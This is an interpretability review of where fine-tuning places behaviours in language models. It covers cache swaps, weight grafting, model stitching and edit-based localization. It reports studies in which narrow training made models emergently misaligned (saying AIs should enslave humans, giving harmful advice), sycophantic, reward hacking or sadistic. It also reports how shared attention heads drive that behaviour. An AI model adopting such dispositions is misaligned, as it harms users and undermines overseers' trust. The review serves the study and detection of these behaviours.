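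The experiments replace one model's key-value cache with the other's, in both directions between the base and fine-tuned models. The smallest replacement covers every prompt token except the last, the next covers the whole prompt, and the largest also covers the answer. In the largest, one model picks each new token, the other computes the keys and values for that token, and the first model uses them to pick the next token.

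Conventions mostly transferred with the cache. A base model using a fine-tuned model's cache answered in German or refused harmless requests, although its own weights were unchanged. Dispositions also transferred substantially once the swap included the last prompt token or the answer. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave clearly misaligned answers to 7.2% of open-ended questions, as scored by a judge model. The base model gave none with its own cache and 4.8% with the fine-tuned cache throughout. When fine-tuned models used the base model's cache, they mostly lost both conventions and dispositions, although removing sycophancy generally required the larger swaps.

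Capabilities behaved differently. The base models could not produce the data format or the labelled trees when they read a fine-tuned model's cache, and they produced the phonetic symbols only partly. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their capabilities when they read a base model's prompt cache. Replacing the cache during the answer as well damaged the data format and the trees, but 17% to 41% of the tree attempts collapsed into repetition, so part of that loss reflects a general breakdown.

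The table shows these results alongside the threshold example. The signal values are invented, but the behaviours are those Loos and Eberle found to follow each pattern.

| Signal added while reading / writing | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 / 0.3 | Shows it | Loses it | Most conventions, misalignment, sycophancy |
| 1.2 / 1.2 | Shows it | Keeps it | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
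| 0.6 / 0.6 | Lacks it | Loses it | Misalignment on Qwen when the swap omits the last prompt token |
| 0.3 / 1.2 | Lacks it | Keeps it | Data format, labelled trees, phonetic symbols |

Loos and Eberle describe the behaviours in the top row as "in the cache" and those in the bottom row as "in the weights". These labels are easy to misread, because the fine-tuned weights also computed the cache. The changed weights have their effect while the model reads the prompt in the top row, and while it writes its response in the bottom row. The swap shows when the change has its effect, but it doesn't show which weight matrices are responsible.

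The experiment may also have separated behaviours that the base model can already produce from behaviours that it cannot, rather than dispositions from capabilities. A plain instruction can produce all four conventions in the base model, whereas the labels for the trees (117 intents and 77 slots) appear only in the training data. Loos and Eberle also cite work showing that a cache can carry a skill, in which researchers trained cache entries directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Loos and Eberle's own result therefore describes only what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache.

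### A few pivotal tokens

The two smaller swaps differ by a single token, yet they had quite different effects on the dispositions. To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the replaced cache one token at a time and scored the result by

s = D_base / (D_base + D_ft),

where D_base and D_ft are the average KL divergences of the patched model's next-token probabilities from those of the base model and the fine-tuned model. A score of 0 means that the patched model matches the base model, and 1 that it matches the fine-tuned one.

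For most behaviours, the score moved in jumps. When the base version of Qwen2.5 received the fine-tuned cache, the score for German, lowercase writing, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment rose within the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), especially at formatting markers and the tokens of the name "Qwen". The user's message added little. The score then jumped again at the markers between that message and the answer, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and almost the entire shift came at those last markers. With the fine-tuned cache in place up to the end of the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions was still only 0.02 to 0.17. Sycophancy was unusual because its score kept rising during the answer.

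The score measures only relative distance, so a patched model that has moved far from both parents, with a divergence of 5 from each, gets 0.5 and looks like a halfway point. However, the jumps broadly agree with the behaviour in the three fixed swaps.

The pivotal tokens are identical in every training example, which may explain why they are pivotal. A change at a token that is always present affects every later answer, so training can lower the loss by making the change there. If this explanation is right, the location of a disposition depends partly on the format of the training data.

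Other work from 2026 supports this. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that formatting tokens carry fine-tuned behaviour over to unrelated questions. According to the project page, they trained a model to refuse questions about finance, and it then refused off-topic questions at a rate of 0.91. Loos and Eberle report that the same group restored alignment in misaligned models by giving them the base model's cache for everything before the user's question.

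In a follow-up, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models under 15 different system prompts to acquire habits such as mentioning goblins, and measured how far each habit spread to other system prompts. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's, one layer at a time. When a goblin habit had stayed confined to its training prompt, replacing activity at the system prompt reduced it substantially, while replacing activity at the markers that open the assistant's turn had little effect. The pattern was reversed for the habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant", which had spread widely. Spread and position were similarly related for reward hacking, in which a model passes the visible tests for a program without solving the task. The system prompt used in training can therefore affect which tokens a habit depends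 on.

### How hard the model was trained

Almost all of the cache results come from LoRA at one fairly low learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle varied this rate when training Qwen2.5 to answer in German, and left the last prompt token out of the swap. At LoRA learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002, the base model answered in German 78% to 97% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache. The fine-tuned model relied much less on its own cache at higher rates. At the standard rate of 0.00001, it stopped answering in German when it read the base model's cache instead. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%.

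Full fine-tuning gave much the same curve as LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, sycophancy persisted without the fine-tuned prompt cache in 45% to 80% of answers after full fine-tuning, compared with 9% to 24% after LoRA. Misalignment, by contrast, appeared in at most 1% of answers when the base model used a fully fine-tuned model's prompt cache, and in at most 2% when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, compared with 5% to 8% with nothing swapped. At that strength of training, misalignment seems to have required changes both to how the model read the prompt and to how it wrote the answer.

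Part of the loss of reliance on the cache could arise even if the location of the change stayed the same. If both contributions in the top row of the table were multiplied by four, fine-tuning would add 4.8 during reading and 1.2 during writing. The proportions would be unchanged, but the fine-tuned model would now keep the habit without its cache. Scaling alone cannot explain the result for full fine-tuning at the highest rate, where the model answered almost entirely in German but its cache produced German in only 21% of the base model's answers. In that case, the habit had largely moved to the writing stage. The finding that dispositions transfer with the processed prompt therefore holds best for light LoRA training, and may not hold when a whole model is fine-tuned more aggressively.

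### Swapping weights to trace a fact

Activation patching cannot distinguish a component that produces information from one that passes it on. Nief and colleagues address this with dynamic weight grafting, in which they choose, at each token, which weight matrices come from the fine-tuned model and which from the original. This changes only the computation done on the incoming activity, not the activity itself.

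The two approaches overlap. Using all the fine-tuned weights on the prompt and the original weights afterwards is the same computation as giving the base model a prompt cache computed by the fine-tuned model. Grafting can also apply the fine-tuned weights to isolated tokens in the middle of a sentence, and to single matrices within a layer.

Nief and colleagues used this swapping method to trace newly learned facts. They trained four small models on about 10,000 short texts built from 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. The test sentence named one actor and stopped just before the other's name. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them only at the other tokens gave accuracy near zero.

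The fact could reach the answer in two ways. The model could attach it to the actor's name while reading the name ("enrichment") or retrieve it at the last token ("recall"). Sometimes either was enough alone. To find which weights recall depends on, the researchers used a second model that had learned the same kinds of sentence with the actors in only one order. Models trained on "A starred with B" generally fail to learn "B starred with A", so this model had learned the task but not the fact being tested. In Gemma and Llama, recall needed fact-specific weights mainly in the attention output matrix and in the feed-forward layers near the end of the network. The weights that determine which tokens the model attends to needed only general training on the task.

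Comparing this with the cache experiments suggests why a fact and a disposition might be encoded at different tokens. A fact about one actor is useful only when that actor comes up, so the model must tie it to the actor's name or to the point where it answers. A habit of agreeing or refusing applies to almost any prompt, so it can be encoded at a formatting marker. The comparison is indirect because Nief and colleagues did not train dispositions, and Loos and Eberle did not train new facts. Grafting fine-tuned weights at the formatting markers alone, one matrix at a time, would test this explanation and show which weights write the disposition there.

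### Which layers matter

Cache swaps replace every layer at once, so they can localise an effect to a position in the text but not to a layer. Chaudhury (2025) makes a much stronger claim about depth in *Alignment Is Localized*, which compares the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version. For each of 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, he copied one layer's activity at a time from the tuned model into the pretrained one and measured how much the preferred response's lead in log-probability grew. The gains were concentrated in the middle of the 16 layers. A sparse regression predicting each pair's gain from the distance between the two models' activity at every layer gave only layer 8 a nonzero coefficient.

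That coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks. It is negative (−0.18), so pairs on which the models differed more at layer 8 tended to gain less. Regression of this kind also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated because each adds to the same residual stream, so with only 80 pairs, the choice of layer 8 over layer 7 or 9 could be close to arbitrary.

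In the patching experiments, copying activity from the pretrained model into the tuned one had minimal effect, so the tuned model did not rely on the middle layers in the way the paper's word "bottleneck" implies. The late-layer results are also puzzling. If the patch replaced the whole residual stream, copying the tuned model's last-layer activity into the pretrained model should have reproduced the tuned model's output almost exactly. Little effect there would mean that the two models hardly differed on these pairs, and the larger gains in the middle layers would then come from mixing the two models.

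The comparison also does not isolate preference training. The methods section describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, while a figure labels it DPO, and any difference between the two checkpoints could contribute to the result. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one model family and part of one dataset. The result is a reason to look at the middle layers of other models, but it is far too little evidence for the general claim in the paper's title.

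*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a more careful study of depth, shows that the changed weights and the activity they produce can be in different places. Laubrock asked models whether German texts had been written by a person or an AI. This is a judgement and not quite a disposition, but as with sycophancy, the models represented the right answer internally better than they gave it. To measure how well their answers separated the two kinds of text, Laubrock used d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when the answers tend the wrong way. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.04 in the model Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. Later preference training hardly changed it in either model.

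Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. With its first 8 of 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned version, Apertus scored 0.59, as good as the base model. It scored −0.50 when the first 8 layers were fine-tuned and the other 24 came from the base version. The weights responsible for the difference were therefore in the early layers.

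By the middle of the network, the relevant activity had moved to the tokens after the text. At layer 16, copying the states of the text changed nothing in either model, while copying the states at the question and answer cue that followed it transferred the whole difference. The fine-tuned Apertus rose to 0.41 when it received the base model's states, and the base model fell to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned ones. Patching only the middle layers would have shown a strong effect, but a search for the responsible weights would have had to start several layers lower.

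Two of these scores, −0.50 and −0.42, are well below either parent model's. Laubrock suggests that small disturbances can reorder judgements that are close to chance, and the same hybrids stayed near their parents on a control task where the models did well. Hybrids can evidently behave in ways that neither parent does, so a result from patching in one direction needs to be checked by patching in the other.

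Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, offers another check, aimed at claims that a change is in the late layers. Write Y for the lead, in logits, of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token over the base model's. Replace the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones twice, once on top of the base model's early layers and once on top of the fine-tuned early layers. The difference between the two gains in Y,

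C = gain after fine-tuned early layers − gain after base early layers,

is near zero if the late change works by itself, and positive if it depends on what fine-tuning did earlier.

The late layers of OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, produced a gain of 3.43 on the base model's early layers and 3.28 on its own, so their effect barely depended on fine-tuning in the early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average gain was 0.76 on base early layers and 2.44 on tuned ones, so most of the late layers' apparent effect required the tuned early layers. In the Tulu series, C rose from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model. These are successive versions of one model, so the rise does not prove that DPO has this effect in general.

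A controlled experiment shows that models can produce the same output with different internal arrangements. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses in four formats, with one model in each pair receiving the request in ordinary words and the other in an invented code. Learning the code raised C by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could therefore train the same visible behaviour twice and find that only one version persists when its late layers are transplanted.

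### Traces on unrelated text

All of these swaps are used to locate a behaviour that is already known. The difference in activity between two models can also help when nobody knows what the fine-tuning taught. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activity from the other's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the texts.

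The averages were easy to interpret. One technique turns such a vector into the words it most resembles, which for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the vector during use, as a steering vector, made the model write text much like its training data, even when asked for a joke about a barista.

To measure how informative this was, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the agent to identify the broad subject, and a 4 or more required specific details.

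| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activity differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These rates measure how well topics were detected more than how well dispositions were. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents, and only six had learned emergent misalignment. For those six, a score of 2 required only identifying the subject of the training data (medicine, finance or extreme sports) or recognising that the advice was bad. An auditor could learn from the trace that a model had been trained on a lot of financial advice and still not know whether it had become reckless or just more likely to talk about money.

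The trace also seems to come from the narrowness of the training. When every example shares a subject, a model can reduce its error by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the trace with the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace is a form of overfitting.

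Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. One ordinary document for every ten training documents already weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. However, models sometimes learned the intended false facts less well, most clearly a small Llama model. These experiments used only false-fact models, so nobody has shown that a disposition would remain intact while its trace disappeared. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and teaches many dispositions, also left little or no detectable trace.

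Model organisms may therefore make dispositions look easier to read than they are in the models that companies release. The same concern applies to the cache experiments, where each of the 12 fine-tunes repeated one kind of example thousands of times behind the same formatting tokens. That repetition makes it easier for training to produce a constant signal at a fixed position. Repeating the swaps on models trained on a mix of subjects, system prompts and formats would show whether a few tokens are pivotal for dispositions in general or only after training on narrow datasets.

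## Comparing models trained separately to the same disposition

A disposition found in one part of a fine-tuned model might be there only because of how that training run happened to go. To check, researchers can train the disposition again with a different random seed or dataset. If it has a natural place in the network, it should end up in the same part each time.

We should expect some agreement between separately trained models whatever they learn, because they usually start from the same base model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changes many of the same weights regardless of what the model is learning, and updates also share some directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compared the 16 strongest output directions of different updates to a small language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped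 by 0.34 to 0.51, runs on different data by 0.12 to 0.13, and an update and random directions by 0.02. The overlap between runs on different data comes from directions common to fine-tuning in general, so a search for a shared disposition needs models trained on something else as a control.

### Similar behaviour from different weights

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with LoRA, then repeated the training with another seed. The cosine similarity between the two runs' weight changes was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. But a model with the average of the two runs' weights had almost the same loss, which suggests both runs had reached the same solution. The strongest output directions of the two changes agreed at 0.99, while the strongest input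 directions agreed at 0.07.

LoRA's random start explains this mismatch. Training begins with the matrix B at zero and A filled with random numbers. Suppose full fine-tuning would change a weight matrix along u vᵀ, reading the direction v and writing the direction u. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's first step changes only B, and the result is proportional to

ΔW ∝ u (AᵀA v)ᵀ.

The output direction u is the same for every seed. The input direction, AᵀAv, keeps only the part of v that lies in the span of A's few random rows, so two runs with different A have almost unrelated input directions. Both models still respond to v, because the inner product of v and AᵀAv is the squared length of Av, which is positive unless Av is zero.

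In other kinds of model, LoRA updates with dissimilar weights also have similar effects. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), updates from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, but their effects on the model's predictions correlated at 0.93. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports similarities of 0.14 to 0.24 between the updates of image-and-text models, and 0.93 to 0.97 between their effects on how the models match images to prompts. None of these experiments trained a disposition, but the cause is in LoRA itself, so it should affect dispositions too. A low similarity between two LoRA updates is therefore poor evidence that the models learned different things.

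A shared seed can instead make updates look more alike. With the seed fixed, Nikolich and colleagues found a similarity of 0.996 between the updates from training on all the sampled solutions and from training on only the correct ones. The DPO update, however, was almost perpendicular to the supervised ones even with the same seed, and the loss rose sharply at weights partway between a DPO model and one of the others. The DPO run also used a tenth of the learning rate and far fewer examples, so the objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

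*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained with different seeds matched on loss and benchmarks but generalised differently. This is another reason to measure a disposition in each model before trying to locate it.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones, suits this test particularly well because very different datasets can produce it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, where they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every response in the training data contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks. In response to harmless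 questions unrelated to code, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.

To measure misalignment, researchers sampled answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score each answer for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the same group had found a rate of only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

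Three control experiments did not produce similar behaviour. One trained the model on secure code and another trained it to comply with harmful requests. The third used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. This third control is the most informative because only the apparent reason for the responses differed. Betley and colleagues infer that what the model learns depends on the apparent intent behind the responses as well as their content.

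Other narrow datasets also produce emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, and other groups used bad medical, financial and sports advice. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* hypothesises that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening them by training on one topic affects behaviour on others. If so, training one model on bad medical advice and another on bad financial advice should strengthen some of the same features in both.

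### The same heads in three models

Training did shift the models' activity in similar directions. Nadaf compared three published models, trained on the medical, financial and sports advice, and found a directional agreement of 0.90, against 0.11 for random LoRA updates of matching size. Soligo and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a direction taken from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in others.

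Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads behind such a direction. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model separately on each of the same three kinds of advice. To get a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, they subtracted its average activity on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activity along the direction at layer 23.

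Three heads were among the top five in all three models, two of them in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Three random selections of five from the 368 available heads would almost never have even one head in common. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, just below the point of measurement, but even with random selection from only the 96 heads in those layers, the expected number common to all three selections would be about 0.01.

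To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads from base model | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
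| Random heads from base model | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the replacement had not simply broken the models. The medical result is the weakest, since random heads account for about a third of the fall. Copying heads the other way, from a fine-tuned model into the base model, had less effect. Copying all five moved the base model's activity along the misalignment direction 22% of the way to the medical model's, 48% of the way to the financial model's and 52% of the way to the sports model's. The rest of the shift came from elsewhere in the network.

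To test whether the shared heads do the same thing in different models, Haseeb and Tahir moved the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They then measured the receiving model's preference for prewritten misaligned responses over aligned ones, in log-probability per token. In the financial model, this preference was 0.013 with its own head outputs and −0.107 with the base model's. The medical model's outputs raised it to −0.037, restoring roughly 59% of the lost preference. Across all six pairings, the average recovery ranged from 59% to 119%. This suggests the heads are partly interchangeable, but the averages come from only eight or nine prompts, and individual results ranged from 2% to 273%.

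The experiment used different datasets but the same seed. If the seed also fixed LoRA's random initial weights, the three updates started with the same random input directions, which may have made them more likely to agree. The misaligned and aligned responses used to find the misalignment directions also came only from the medical model.

The most important limitation, which is common in activation patching, is that these three heads might only be passing on a signal produced by changed weights elsewhere in the model. All three models inherited the heads from the same base model, where the heads may already have moved this kind of information to the end of the prompt. Applying only the weight changes in those heads to the base model would show whether training put the disposition there.

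### Dividing an update into tone and belief

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for shared parts in the weight updates themselves. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each LoRA update used about 343 reactions, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The events were the same for every belief.

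The effects went well beyond the training examples. On a questionnaire about topics such as coping and memory, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief on 31% to 41% of items, up from 17%. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" as models trained on the "capable" ones. This is a disposition in the sense used here, whether or not "belief" is the right word for it. It is also distinct from emergent misalignment, since these models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time.

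In three models, fine-tuning with different random seeds changed average activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 between seeds. Adding this change as a steering vector at a single layer of the original model reproduced at best 30% to 60% of the shift in questionnaire answers.

To study the weights, Wu and colleagues divided each update into three parts:

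ΔW = shared part + tone part + belief-specific part

The shared part is what all six updates have in common. The tone part comes from the difference between the average updates for the three negative beliefs and the three positive ones. The rest of each update is specific to its belief. The group estimated these parts from two seeds and tested them on the updates from a third.

The table shows how often a model chose the trained belief when it chose a reply with the right tone. Chance is 33.3%, because each tone has three beliefs.

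| Update used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 51.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Without its own belief-specific part | 44.8% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Without the part for another belief of the same tone | 49.9% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Shared and tone parts only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Removing the part of the weight update specific to a belief made the model less likely to choose that belief, while removing the part specific to another belief made almost no difference. Neither removal had much effect on tone. In Llama, for example, 76.9% of choices had the right tone with the full update and 77.2% without the belief-specific part. So the part of the update that makes a model negative is at least partly separable from the part that makes it choose the belief that it is incapable rather than unlovable.

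The last row has to be 33.3% because models trained on the three beliefs of one tone are identical when only the shared and tone parts remain. These reduced models still chose the right tone 71% to 77% of the time and kept 36% to 47% of the full shift towards the trained belief, so a substantial part of the apparent belief was general positivity or negativity. None of the tests removed the shared part or the tone part alone, so they do not show how much each contributed.

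The second row also shows how well the weights agree between seeds. Removing the belief-specific part estimated from two seeds reduced the third seed's preference for the right belief, measured from chance, by 35% in Llama, 41% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. Some of what makes an update specific to a belief therefore recurs across seeds, but most of the preference remained after the removal. The seeds agreed much more closely in activity than in weights.

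The agreement may be that close partly because the trained disposition was fairly crude. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had mostly learned to favour certain replies regardless of the situation, and a fixed vector can produce that effect. Agreement might be lower for a disposition such as sycophancy, where the right vector depends on what the user has said.

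### Personas from prompts and personas from training

A prompt can give a model a disposition without changing its weights. If fine-tuning produces the same disposition through the same internal mechanism, a measurement that works on the prompted model should also work on the fine-tuned one.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with preferences between tasks. They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to complete, and used its choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual scores at 0.87.

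The probe also worked when a prompt gave Gemma a different persona. The ordinary assistant's probe made predictions that correlated at +0.24 with the preferences of an "evil" persona, even though the two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have scored about −0.15. Among seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, each persona's probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest. The average correlation was about 0.44. Adding the assistant's probe direction to one task and subtracting it from the other also controlled which task each prompted persona chose.

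The result was very different for a persona trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to act as a sadist, and the resulting model chose the harmful task in 78% of the pairs that tested for this. Each probe predicted the preferences of its own model, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, but not those of the other model. The correlation was −0.10 when the assistant's probe was applied to the sadist and +0.05 when the sadist's probe was applied to the assistant.

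However, the probe did transfer to trained personas in Llama-3.1-8B, so that result may not mean that fine-tuning creates a separate system of preferences while prompting reuses the existing one. The probe beat the similarity baseline for all eleven characters tested, including a misaligned one whose preferences correlated at −0.14 with the original model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These results use the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe somewhat.

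The failure could therefore be due to the Qwen model, the sadist persona or the strength of the training. The high correlations for prompted personas come from Gemma, so they differ from the sadist result in both the model and the source of the persona. Even on the ordinary Qwen assistant, steering with the probe direction didn't work as it had in Gemma. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give one model the same persona by prompt and by fine-tuning, and apply the same probe to both versions.

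Probes with different vectors can also transfer to one another's data. The probes for Gemma's seven personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet probes for one persona predicted the preferences of others. As with LoRA updates, nearly perpendicular vectors can produce similar outputs from the activations that actually occur.

### Response length and unstable signatures

Separate runs might also agree because their datasets share a superficial feature. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a feature in the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The safe advice removed most of the resulting misalignment within about 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

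However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers, the realigned model could become misaligned again. The apparently rapid and lasting realignment had depended largely on response length.

Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an internal signature of emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the direction of a rank-one LoRA update changes sharply during training, around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw a similar spike near step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and later rounds had many peaks and troughs whichever way the model was changing.

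Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment themselves. Response length also cannot explain the control in which Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and changed only the request. But Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when they asked the model to answer inside a Python template, so any single rate reflects the test as much as the model.

The objection matters more for the shared heads. The medical, financial and sports datasets came from the same research group, which used language models to write them in much the same way. A direction that separates misaligned from aligned responses may therefore partly reflect a common style, such as brief and confident advice. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may include style. Replacing the heads did reduce misaligned answers, so they affect more than style. But to show that the heads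 recur because of misalignment, researchers would need fine-tunes that share the style and length of the bad advice without its content. A model trained on good medical advice partly meets this need. Replacing the top five heads from the bad-medical-advice model in this model barely changed its preference between aligned and misaligned responses. The random updates in Nadaf's comparison do not control for style.

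The belief experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because Wu and colleagues scored prewritten replies of similar length, used the same situations for all six beliefs, and compared the belief-trained models with others trained on neutral reactions. The unstable signature concerns the path the weights take during training. Models can follow different paths and still finish with similar activity, so the instability does not contradict the agreement found between finished models.

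### Shared directions and shared weights

Separate runs are much more similar in their activations than in their weight changes. A likely reason is that the base model already has a direction for recklessness or self-doubt, and its later layers already respond to it. Every run could then produce the disposition by increasing activity along that direction, which many different weight changes can do. Nadaf found that preventing weight updates along the shared direction did not stop misalignment from forming.

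A shared direction is therefore evidence about what the base model makes easy to learn. It is weak evidence about which weights a given run used, and it may not appear in a model with different pretraining. All the comparisons of heads and directions described here were between fine-tunes of the same base model. Repeating them on base models that differ only in their pretraining seed would show whether a disposition's location depends on the disposition itself or on the base model.

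A steering vector found in one fine-tuned model may well work on another model fine-tuned from the same base model, as it did for emergent misalignment. A list of changed weights is much less likely to transfer, so undoing the training itself requires the difference between each model's own weights and the base model's.

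## What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers often test where a behaviour is located by editing the heads, neurons or weights they suspect of producing it. If the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that those components hold it. This is true by definition if "hold" only means that editing those components is enough to change the behaviour. But researchers usually mean that the model was already using those components for the behaviour before the edit. To test this stronger claim, they have to make the same kind of edit in places where nobody expects to find the behaviour.

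### Rewriting a fact in almost any layer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) ran such a check on facts. It used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to estimate where a model stores a fact. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activity from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The layers that restore the most probability are the estimated location of the fact.

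Hase and colleagues mainly edited with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had used average tracing results to pick layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried rewriting them at layer 6 and at eight other layers. Edits at layer 6 did not work better on the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and near zero in most layers, but it should have been positive if a fact's location determined where to edit it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

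ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's failures. But the near-perfect scores support the same conclusion more simply, because ROME could rewrite a fact at almost any layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of it. The result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

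Tracing predicted an edit's success better when the edit, like tracing itself, had to restore the true answer on a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

All of this concerns facts, and a model may hold dispositions differently. A disposition needs its own test.

### Truthfulness at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested truthfulness, a disposition in the sense used here. It repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers.

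The original method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. It keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, it subtracts the head's average output on false answers from its average on true ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the head's output as the model writes. Judge models rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The final score is the product of the two average ratings, so a model can't score well by giving only noncommittal answers.

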